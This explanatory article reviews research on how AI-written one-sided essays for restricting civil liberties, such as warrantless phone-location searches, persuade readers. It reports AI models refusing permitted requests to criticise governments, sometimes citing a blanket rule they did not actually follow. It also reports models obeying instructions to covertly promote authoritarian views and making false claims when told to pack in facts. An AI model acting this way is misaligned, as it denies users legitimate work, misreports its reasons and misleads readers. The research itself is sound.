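# How One-Sided AI-Written Essays for Restricting Civil Liberties Affect Their Readers

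## The essay, its readers and how a change of mind is measured

People ask AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots) for many kinds of political writing, including persuasive essays for rights-restricting policies. A rights-restricting policy narrows a civil liberty such as privacy, free speech, assembly or due process, whether or not the restriction is justified. The person who asks may be a student with a debate assignment or a political campaigner. The essay then reaches one reader or many, and it may change what they think.

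Psychologists have run experiments on persuasive messages since the 1940s, and in recent years political scientists have run similar ones with text from language models. Other researchers have audited how often AI assistants agree to write one-sided essays for restricting civil liberties. Nobody seems to have run a single study that covers all of this, testing several versions of an AI-written essay for restricting a liberty and questioning its readers again weeks later. Any answer has to draw on related experiments, some of which match the question more closely than others.

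### Police and phone location records

An essay might argue, for example, that the police should be allowed to search every phone's stored location records without a warrant. Phones and their apps log the phone's location, often every few minutes, and companies keep many of these logs. Macdonald (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that the logs can reveal a person's home, workplace, visits to medical offices and houses of worship, and even which friends' phones were moving alongside theirs.

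The US Constitution would be an obstacle to this policy. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that when police obtain a phone's location records from a company, they are conducting a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Such searches generally require a warrant from a judge. The case began with the robbery of a Virginia credit union in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant for a "geofence", a circle with a 150-metre radius around the building. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle during a one-hour window. Officers narrowed the list to nine users and then to three, and Google gave them those three users' names. One of the three, Okello Chatrie, later pleaded guilty.

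The opposing view had serious supporters, including the federal government, which called geofence warrants a critical tool and denied that they amounted to a search, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026). The appeals court had split seven to seven on that point. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports the reasons Justice Samuel Alito gave in a part of his dissent that Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined: the request covered a short time, it centred on a public place, and Chatrie had opted in to sharing his location with Google. Neither justice defended anything as broad as the policy in the example. Alito wrote that police would still need a warrant for a week or more of sensitive location data that users had not voluntarily shared. The essay goes further than the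 dissent, but a competent writer could use the dissent's arguments to make it sound respectable.

An essay's effect on its readers is a separate question from who is right about the policy. A researcher can show that an essay raised support for the policy by four points without deciding whether support should be higher or lower.

### Five possible replies

An assistant that receives the request could return any of five things.

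A one-sided essay gives only the arguments for its conclusion. It would open with the Virginia robbery, stress that the police had no other lead, and add that phone users had already given their location to a company. It would not mention medical visits or innocent bystanders.

The assistant could also return the same essay unchanged but add a caveat, a note about the text itself, such as "An AI wrote this essay to persuade, and it leaves out the other side." The caveat gives the reader a reason to be wary of the essay but not of the policy.

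An essay with an unanswered counterargument (researchers call it a non-refutational two-sided message) concedes a point without rebutting it. For example, one paragraph would admit that police can see from the records where thousands of innocent people worship or see a doctor, and the next would return to how the records help catch robbers.

An essay that also answers the counterargument is a refutational two-sided message. It makes the same concession and then replies to it, for instance by saying that officers would start from anonymous dots on a map and learn names only for the few phones that fit the crime, as in Virginia, where 19 users were narrowed to three. The reply can persuade readers even if it is weak. This one is weak because the warrant required those steps in Virginia, and the essay argues for doing without warrants.

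The last case is a refusal, in which the assistant declines to write all or part of the essay. It may offer an alternative, such as a summary of both sides. The user may accept that, write the essay without the assistant or try another one.

### Who reads it

The person who requested the essay is its first reader and an unusual one, because they know that an assistant wrote it, know that it is one-sided because they asked for that, and see any caveat that comes with it. Only the requester sees a refusal. Many requesters presumably supported the policy already, so the essay has less room to change their views, though working on a text may affect a person differently from reading one.

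A stranger who reads the essay in a newspaper or on a web page, by contrast, doesn't know where it came from. Such readers are probably common. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026. The best figures for newspapers come from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which used an AI detector on about 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. At three national papers, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of news articles from the same period. A manual check of 200 flagged articles found only seven that disclosed the use of AI.

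Both sets of figures rest on detectors from one company, Pangram Labs, which employs some of the newspaper study's co-authors. Most of the flagged opinion pieces also mixed human and AI passages, and a detector cannot show whether the person or the AI supplied the argument. Still, individual cases fit the general picture of undisclosed use. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) recounts that the financier Stanley Druckenmiller published an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* and acknowledged using AI when a reporter called to ask. The journalism site Nieman Lab then contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who responded would accept an AI-written opinion piece, though they can enforce that rule only against text they recognise as AI-written.

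A note at the top of an assistant's reply takes a second to delete, so the stranger may read the one-sided essay without the warning that the person who asked for it saw. A counterargument inside the essay is more likely to remain when the essay is copied, if only because removing it takes some editing.

Some readers later hear the opposing case. For example, someone might read the essay on Monday and find it persuasive, then on Friday hear a privacy lawyer explain what a month of location records reveals. This reader may or may not have asked for the essay. Experiments on two-sided messages and on resistance to persuasion try to determine whether the essay remains more persuasive afterwards if it had already addressed the lawyer's point than if it had left it out.

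### Careful reading and reliance on cues

The standard framework for explaining why a note about authorship would affect a reader differently from an argument about privacy is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the arguments in a message. People do more of it when the subject matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to follow the arguments.

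Readers who elaborate take what Petty and Cacioppo called the central route. They check the essay's claims against what they already know, and the thoughts this prompts determine whether they are persuaded. Support rises if those thoughts are mostly favourable ("they really had no other way to find him") and stays the same or falls if they are mostly objections, so a weak argument can persuade an attentive reader less than a distracted one. Opinions formed this way tend to last longer and resist later attack better. These readers also think about any counterarguments in the essay, and one that the essay raises but doesn't answer may give them an objection they would otherwise have missed.

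The peripheral route takes much less effort. The reader relies on cues, such as an author who looks like an expert, fluent prose, what seems like a lot of reasons, or publication in a respected newspaper. These cues make the conclusion seem safe to accept, so support shifts, but the shift tends to fade sooner than one produced by the central route. A caveat such as "an AI wrote this" can act as a cue against the conclusion, and it might make little difference to a reader who was following the arguments closely. But it might also cause an inattentive reader to slow down and start checking, which would move that reader to the central route. Because the same feature can serve as a cue, an argument or a prompt to think harder, the model can explain nearly any result after the fact. This is a known weakness, and it makes the model more useful for deciding what an experiment should measure than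 for predicting its results.

### Measuring the change

Attitude change is the effect of a message on support for a policy, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 (completely opposed) to 100 (completely in favour). Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the essay, so they compare groups. They recruit, say, 1,000 people and randomly assign each one to read the essay or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated, such as an article about gardening. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, trust in the police and everything else, including traits the researchers did not think to ask about. If support afterwards averages 46 among those who read the essay and 42 in the control group, the estimated effect of the essay is 4 points.

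A before-and-after difference alone is weaker evidence. Suppose both groups had started at 41, and the essay's readers then rose by 5 points while the control group, which read no essay, rose by 1. Without the control group, researchers would attribute all 5 points to the essay. But something else raised the control group's score, perhaps a kidnapping in that week's news or people's tendency to answer a question a little differently the second time. In a real study, this drift can be as large as the essay's effect, and it can go in either direction. In many good experiments, researchers use a control group and also ask the question both before and after, because the earlier answers make the comparison more precise.

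Even then, the 4-point difference needs careful interpretation. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. The same average could also come from every reader moving a little, or from one in ten moving 40 points while the rest did not move at all. And a control group that reads about gardening does not rule out the possibility that some of the essay's readers may have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly.

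Studies use different scales, so researchers compare them by converting each result to a standardised effect size. The usual one, *d*, is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the 4-point difference gives a *d* of 4 / 25 = 0.16. A difference of 0.24 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 gives the same *d*. Older persuasion research often reports a correlation, *r*, instead. For small effects and groups of equal size, *r* is about half of *d*, or 0.08 here.

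A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives the more precise ones more weight. If one experiment finds an effect of 4 points, and a second, larger experiment on the same essay finds an effect of 1 point with half the margin of error, the simplest kind of meta-analysis gives the second result four times the weight. The pooled estimate is then (1 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 1.6 points, compared with a plain average of 2.5. Other methods allow the true effect to differ between studies, which is often more realistic. Whichever method is used, the pooled estimate will be too high if journals mostly publish the experiments that found an effect.

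### From one reader to all of them

An effect on the average reader says little about an essay's overall influence until one knows how many people read it and how long the change lasts. A rough way to combine the three is a product:

total effect = number of readers × average change per reader × share that persists

Researchers measure the last term, persistence, by asking both groups again after days or weeks. If support a month later averages 44 among the essay's readers and 42 in the control group, 2 of the original 4 points remain and persistence is 50%. For an essay with 10,000 readers, the total is then 10,000 × 4 × 0.5 = 20,000 points. For an essay read only by the person who requested it, the total is 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2 points.

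The unit is useful only for comparisons. Suppose, with invented figures, that an essay has 5,000 readers and a caveat cuts their average change from 4 points to 3. If every reader sees the caveat, the total drops from 20,000 to 15,000. If nine in ten see a copy without it, the total drops only to 19,500. A refusal reduces the number of readers instead, but only by those who would not have read a similar essay from another source.

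The product is also the same whether forty people move by one point or one person moves by forty, though the political effects differ. A shift from 48 to 52 may turn an opponent into a supporter, while a shift from 5 to 9 leaves a firm opponent in place. The average shift can also be negative, because an essay that annoys its readers can lower their support for the policy it defends.

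## What assistants write when asked to argue for restricting rights

An assistant asked to argue for warrantless phone searches may refuse, or it may write the essay but mention the other side unprompted, which could change the essay's effect on readers. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 bear on both behaviors. In these audits, researchers send a fixed set of prompts to several models and then sort the responses, usually with the help of another model. The results suggest that leading assistants write most one-sided political texts on request, at least for positions that are common in American politics. But the headline figures combine many kinds of requests, and essays for restricting rights can account for only some of them.

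### Matching requests from opposite sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company tests whether its Claude models treat political camps alike. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Each pair asks for the same kind of text on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one text about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Some tasks ask for advocacy ("write a persuasive essay", "argue that"), while others ask for an evaluation of the evidence, a story or a joke.

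Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures. A pair counts as even-handed if both responses show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The second measure is the share of responses that acknowledge the opposing side, and the third is the share of refusals. Four of the six models in the test had these results:

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges the other side | Refuses |
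|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The other two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acknowledged the opposing side less often than these four. Every model complied with the great majority of requests, and more than half of the responses presented only one side.

These rates pool all nine types of task, so the rates for persuasive essays alone could be very different. If each type made up a ninth of the prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 could have left the other side out of every persuasive essay and still reached 46% overall by mentioning it in 52% of its other responses. Its 5% refusal rate could likewise mean that it refused 45% of the requests for persuasive essays and no other requests. The first possibility is more plausible, because a request to evaluate evidence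 invites both sides, unlike a request for a persuasive essay.

The measure of opposing perspectives also combines replies that may affect readers differently. A response can count because it carries a caveat, contains an "although", or sets out the other side's view in full. The measure does not separate objections that the essay answers from those it does not, so the 46% could be mostly essays that rebut objections, mostly essays that concede them without answering, or mostly essays with a note at the top.

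Some responses also avoid the task without refusing it. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed although one only acknowledged that the issue was complex and disputed. Claude rated such pairs lower, and a user who had asked for an essay would probably agree.

### Newer Claude models

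Anthropic repeats the evaluation for new models and publishes the results in the models' system cards, the testing reports that accompany each release. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8% of its responses on claude.ai, the company's chat site, compared with 59.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Both figures are far above the 35% and 46% from November 2025, but Anthropic has adjusted the evaluation since then, so the comparison is rough.

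According to the same card, Opus 5 treated opposing requests more alike than Opus 4.8 did, with the largest gains on prompts that ask the model to advocate a position. Opus 4.8 was more likely to give one side a fuller essay or to attach a disclaimer to only one of the two essays. Anthropic did not report which side got more of the disclaimers. Uneven use of disclaimers matters if they weaken an essay, which is a question for the experiments on labels and warnings.

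Refusals have stayed rare. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of the prompts on claude.ai and acknowledged opposing perspectives at nearly double the rate of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reported that Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the prompts, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 was more likely than any other recent Claude model to acknowledge the other side on claude.ai. Over these ten months, Claude's usual response to a political request has shifted from a one-sided text to one that at least mentions the opposing view. It is unclear how far this holds for persuasive essays in particular.

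Part of the shift may come from the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On claude.ai, those instructions include engaging even-handedly with different viewpoints. Other companies can build products on Claude without them, and Anthropic lets those companies configure the model around their own values if they follow its usage policy. A campaign's in-house writing tool might therefore produce a purely one-sided essay where claude.ai would have added a paragraph on privacy.

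### Requests that models are more likely to refuse

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, tests when AI models stop cooperating with requests for contentious speech. Its founder, a developer known as xlr8harder, wrote prompts on subjects that include political criticism, civil rights and protest, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots* (2025). A judge model labels each response as complete, evasive or a denial.

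SpeechMap classified 64% of about 569,000 responses from 269 models as complete, 28% as denials and 7% as evasive. Completion rates varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 completed 98% of the requests with reasoning and 63% without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 29% without reasoning.

Claude's low score here is compatible with its low refusal rates in Anthropic's evaluation because the two tests use different requests. Anthropic's pairs mostly follow current political debate in the United States, while SpeechMap's set includes requests that most models refuse. SpeechMap's scoring is also stricter, since an evasive answer doesn't count as complete even if the model never refuses. Scores also depend on the judge model. When SpeechMap switched judges, Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 35% to 29% on the same responses.

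The essay on phone records looks more like Anthropic's requests than SpeechMap's hardest ones. The federal government and several judges have defended much of its reasoning, which an assistant can find in news reports on the *Chatrie* case. An essay for banning a religion or abolishing jury trials has far fewer respectable supporters. SpeechMap's overall scores combine civil-rights prompts with all its others, so they don't show how often a model would write either kind of essay.

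A developer can also change a model's willingness without retraining it. Grok 4 Fast completed about 78% of SpeechMap's prompts at release, which was low for an xAI model. xAI then edited the system prompt and asked for a retest, and SpeechMap recorded 94% with reasoning and 98% without. Each audit figure therefore applies only to the configuration tested, at the time of the test.

### Slant that nobody requested

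A model could also favour restrictions when the user has expressed no view. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested for this in 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. It uses a definition of authoritarianism from psychology that has three parts: support for harming people when a proper authority approves, submission to authority, and strong commitment to traditional norms. Only the first two have much to do with civil liberties.

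The researchers first gave the models 15 questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. One statement was that the country needs law and order more than additional civil rights. When the models answered in their own words, the estimated share of authoritarian answers ranged from 15% for YandexGPT 5 to 79% for GigaChat, both Russian models.

Those estimates are loose, because three judge models had to agree before an answer counted as authoritarian, and together they caught only 38% of the answers that human annotators had marked that way. They also wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers corrected for both errors with a standard formula:

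estimated share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the judges flagged 10% of a model's answers, the estimate would be (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03), or 20%. Dividing by 0.35 nearly triples any error in the flagged share, so the 95% interval for GigaChat runs from 52% to 100%.

The models behaved quite differently when asked to write. They completed 1,000 realistic tasks on political subjects, such as drafting a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics, and a separate judge model checked whether each text endorsed authoritarian views without enough criticism. The rates ranged from about 1% to 7.7%. Answers to the multiple-choice version of the questionnaires did not predict these rates, and the open-ended answers predicted them only moderately (a correlation of 0.65, with a wide margin of error).

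None of the 1,000 tasks asked for a particular viewpoint, so they measure the slant that a model adds without being asked. Someone who requests an essay arguing for warrantless searches has already chosen its conclusion, and a model with a 1% slant rate might be as likely to write it as a model with a 7.7% rate.

In another experiment, which comes closer to testing compliance, Einwiller and colleagues gave each model a system prompt telling it to secretly promote authoritarian views. Fifteen of the 17 models then agreed substantially more with authoritarian statements, and the texts they wrote for realistic tasks became much more authoritarian. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, and YandexGPT 5 answered as before. Someone using a product with such a prompt hasn't asked for a one-sided text and has no reason to suspect one, like the newspaper reader in the previous section.

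### Reluctance to criticise restrictive governments

Whether assistants will write the opposing case also affects what readers see. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measured how willing models are to criticise governments. The board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, and it now also studies AI models as an extension of that work.

In March 2026 the researchers sent seven types of prompt to ten models from six companies. One type asked for a protest flyer and another for a satirical limerick, both criticising leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524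 responses in all.

The models refused 34% of the requests to criticise authorities in the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries and none of those about permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16% respectively, although it had refused only 3% of the prompts in Anthropic's evaluation. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III but declined all five against Xi Jinping, and some of these refusals included the claim that it does not write such material about any political leader. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers or limericks.

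The researchers sent every prompt in English from an Australian internet address, so no local law applied to the person asking. They could not tell whether the pattern came from training data, deliberate rules or caution about the safety of protesters. The models often gave this last reason, but a model's stated reason is poor evidence of the real cause. Taiwan is an exception to the pattern, because several models refused to criticise its authorities far more often than those of other democracies.

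Because assistants usually agree to defend restrictions, the board's result could mean that they write more defences than criticisms. Suppose 100 people request an essay defending Thailand's law against insulting the king, and another 100 request a flyer criticising the government that enforces it. If assistants refuse 5% of the essays, about the middle of the range in Anthropic's 2025 evaluation, and 34% of the flyers, they produce 95 defences and 66 criticisms. Defences then make up 59% of the new texts, although demand was equal. If assistants refused 14% of the flyers, the rate for permissive countries, the share would be 52%.

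The 5% is an assumption, since the board did not ask any model to defend a restriction. A model that avoids the subject of the Thai monarchy might refuse both requests, which would eliminate the tilt. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick repeatedly cited human rights as its reason for not supporting the restrictive ones. But the models were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, usually because of the danger.

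The imbalance between essays for and against restrictions is probably small in an American debate about phone records. The models wrote most of the criticism of US authorities that the board's researchers requested, and a privacy advocate should have little trouble getting an essay against warrantless searches. Readers are more likely to encounter a lopsided set of essays when the debate concerns a government that punishes its critics.

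### What the companies' rules allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept requested one-sided writing in principle. Anthropic states in one list that Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks, describe each side in terms its own supporters would recognise, and avoid persuasion that nobody has requested. The word "most" allows for exceptions, but the list doesn't name any.

Anthropic also has an older, less permissive rule. Since early 2024 it has trained some models on a character trait against producing rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising or propaganda. A persuasive essay for a newspaper might fall under either rule, depending on how one reads "unduly". The recent refusal rates suggest that models usually follow the permissive rule. Anthropic seems to restrict deception more firmly than persuasion. In the tests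 on elections, it noted that Claude Opus 5 declined to draft tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of invented people, because someone could use them to fake a grassroots movement.

The paired-prompt evaluation rewards a model for treating the two sides alike, so a model can score well by adding a disclaimer to both essays or to neither. Adding one to the essay for police access but not to the essay for privacy would lower its score, even if the company believed that essays for restricting rights deserve more caution.

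*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, lists five forms of political bias. One is covering only one side of a question on which several legitimate views exist, unless the user asked for a single side. Another is refusing a political request without a valid reason, so by this standard an assistant that refuses to write the phone-records essay may show more bias than one that writes it.

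OpenAI's finding that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias is compatible with ChatGPT writing a large number of one-sided essays every day. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, and a one-sided essay that a user requested would not count as one-sided coverage.

### Arguments for and against writing the essay

People have ordinary reasons to want an essay that argues for restricting rights, whether or not they agree with it. A student assigned the police side in a debate has to argue it, and a privacy lawyer preparing for a hearing needs the strongest version of the government's case. Others want the essay because they believe it. A police association that asks for broader search powers is taking part in normal politics, and the restriction it wants may be justified.

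SpeechMap argues more broadly that because people now use assistants to write, search and argue, a model that avoids certain topics narrows what people can easily express. The Oversight Board adds that a refusal built into a widely used model carries over into products that other companies build on it, often without their users knowing. The board was writing about criticism of governments, but its point about hidden limits applies equally to an unpopular essay in favour of police powers. Companies that refuse such essays also have to decide which policies count as restrictions. Gun control restricts a liberty that many Americans prize, and limits on campaign spending restrict what others regard as free speech. A company would anger nearly everyone by refusing to argue for any of these policies, and would be taking sides if it refused only some.

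The case against assistants writing these essays starts with the readers, who didn't request them. Einwiller and colleagues worry that text from language models can make deference to authority seem normal and restrictions on self-determination seem natural. Ease of production adds to the concern, because a campaigner who once had to write an opinion piece or pay for one can now order fifty versions in an afternoon and submit them under fifty names, and editors will struggle to spot them.

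Some restrictions are also unusually hard to undo. Voters who regret a tax cut can campaign against it, but a ban on demonstrations or on criticising officials removes some of the means they would use to repeal it. On this view, wrongly supporting such a ban does more harm than wrongly opposing it, and treating the two essays alike is the wrong goal. The argument is strongest for limits on speech and assembly. It is weaker for the phone-records policy, which leaves people free to campaign for its repeal, although some may stay away from a protest if they know the police can look up who attended.

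People who think assistants should comply can accept all of this and still doubt that refusing would help. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick that the board requested, and a determined campaigner needs only one assistant that complies. The case for refusing is also weaker if AI-written essays are no more persuasive than the human-written ones that readers would otherwise have seen.

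## Randomised experiments with AI-written political messages

Even an early language model could write political messages about as persuasive as those of ordinary people. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed this in three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. They preregistered all three experiments, publishing their questions and methods of analysis before collecting any data.

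In the first experiment, researchers asked GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to write messages of about 200 words persuading readers to support a total smoking ban in public places. They collected 50 of these messages and another 50 from people who favoured the ban, offering those people a $100 prize for the most persuasive message. Participants rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100, read one message and rated their support again. The control group read about an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. The second experiment repeated the comparison for a ban on assault weapons. The third left out the human-written messages and covered a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

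The table gives the change in support compared with the control group, in points, with 95% intervals.

| Policy | AI message | Human message |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) |
| Four other policies | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) | not tested |

The AI and human messages had similar effects, but the experiments do not rule out a real difference. For the smoking ban, the human messages could have been up to 1.6 points more persuasive, or the AI messages up to 2.1 points more persuasive. A two-point difference would be more than half the size of the total effect, which was under four points.

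Another group read an AI message that somebody had picked as the best of five. These messages raised support for the smoking ban by 5.04 points and for the weapons ban by 2.35 points. Across both experiments, picking the best message added 0.94 points, just short of statistical significance. A campaigner who generates fifty versions of the phone-records essay and sends out the best one may therefore get a slightly larger effect than the average.

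In the weapons experiment, 94% of those who read an AI message thought a person had written it. Readers also rated the AI messages' supposed authors as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human authors.

The policies covered a fairly narrow range. Most are more popular with Democrats than with Republicans, and in the first two experiments the AI messages had a larger effect on people who identified more strongly as Democrats. The two bans restrict what people may do, but neither concerns privacy or speech, which other researchers have studied in survey experiments.

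Newer AI assistants may be slightly more persuasive than ordinary writers. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had British adults write short paragraphs on political questions, and had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT write or rewrite a paragraph for each of them. In June 2026 they showed a selection of these paragraphs to 7,996 other people, who rated their agreement with each proposition before and after reading. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the human-written ones.

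This advantage depended on how much the assistant had changed the impression a paragraph made. Earlier readers had rated the paragraphs on qualities such as clarity and confidence without knowing who wrote them. The AI-assisted paragraph moved readers 2.87 points further than the writer's own when the two had very different scores, but had no detectable advantage when their scores were similar.

Röttger and colleagues call these differences distortion and suggest that the extra persuasion comes from distortion rather than AI assistance itself. But the assisted paragraphs may also have been more persuasive because some of the human ones were poor. The assistants changed readers' impressions most where the human writing was weak, and the researchers could not assign weak and strong writing at random. If weak writing explains the extra persuasion, a practised opinion writer would gain much less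 from an assistant than someone who struggles to fill a paragraph.

The 1.41 points are also a difference between the effects of two texts. If a police association would have written its essay anyway, using an assistant might add about that much per reader. But if it would otherwise have written nothing, the essay's entire effect depends on the assistant's help.

### Why conversations move people further

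Most of the recent large experiments tested conversations, so their headline figures are a poor guide to the effect of essays. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Most participants chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds. Two groups only read a 200-word message. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than its written message did, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points.

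Those gaps were 41% and 52% of the messages' effects, so the messages alone must have moved readers by about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41 = 7.2 and 3.60 / 0.52 = 6.9). That is roughly double what Bai and colleagues found with GPT-3. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) recorded a still larger average change of 9.74 points in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Better models and the choice of issues may each explain part of the spread, since people are probably harder to persuade on an issue they have argued about for years, such as gun control, than on one they have hardly considered. For the phone-records essay, anything from 2 to 10 points seems possible immediately after reading.

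A conversation would persuade people more than an essay partly because participants can raise their own objections. Someone who worries that the police could see who attends a mosque can say so and get a reply on that point, whereas an essay's author has to guess which objections readers will have. Typing replies also keeps people engaged, and a long chat has room for more arguments than a 200-word essay.

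However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies on controversial issues in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were unusually large and could detect a three-point gap that a smaller study might miss.

The largest estimates from the British experiments come from conditions even less like reading an essay. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal tailoring would have an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A newspaper essay cannot be tailored to its readers' earlier answers or adjusted in response to their replies.

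### AI against expert persuaders

Conversation also gives AI an advantage over people that may not carry over to essays. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched participants in live text chats with either an AI model or a human persuader. The AI conversations moved opinions 8.2 points further than conversations with ordinary people, 5.9 points further than those with professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than those with elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI had this lead over the debaters even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

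The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers slowed it down to the debaters' own pace, about 50 words every minute and a half. At full speed, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly.

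A newspaper columnist doesn't have to type under time pressure. She can spend a week on an essay and include as many facts as she likes, so the AI's lead over the debaters is little evidence of how its essays would compare with hers. The experiments by Bai and Röttger don't provide that comparison either, because their human writers were members of the public.

The slower AI wrote only about 350 words per conversation (6.4 replies of 55 words), compared with about 1,900 at full speed, but still moved people by nearly 10 points, more than the roughly 7 points for a 200-word message. The comparison is rough because the issues and models differed, but it suggests that some of the persuasive effect comes from the interaction itself rather than the amount of text.

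### More facts and more errors

If more text persuades better, the obvious explanation is that it can hold more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 by randomly assigning their models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or supplying a lot of facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, with an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

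The extra facts were often wrong. Across all conversations, an automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, however, that share was 78% under the other strategies and 62% when the model was instructed to supply facts. The same instruction was associated with a drop for GPT-4.5, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

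False claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't change attitudes any more. The errors seem to be a by-product of trying to include more facts. Readers may not notice them, though. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

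The same instruction worked less well in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which used it word for word in conversations with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. For GPT-4.1, it reduced the persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Dense facts may therefore make some models more persuasive and others less so, perhaps because a long list of statistics is tiring to read.

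An essay with many facts carries the same risk of error as a conversation. An essay that cites a dozen robberies solved with phone records could persuade readers even if three of those robberies never happened. An editor can check the cases before publication, but nobody does this for a private chat.

### Changing opinions and prompting action

Supporters of warrantless searches may care more about whether readers write to their senators than about opinion scores. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured political action among 14,779 British adults, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants chatted with an AI model that either urged them to sign or discussed a neutral topic. They counted as signers only if they entered their name and email address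 on a separate website.

The persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions, by about 8 pence per person in the first experiment.

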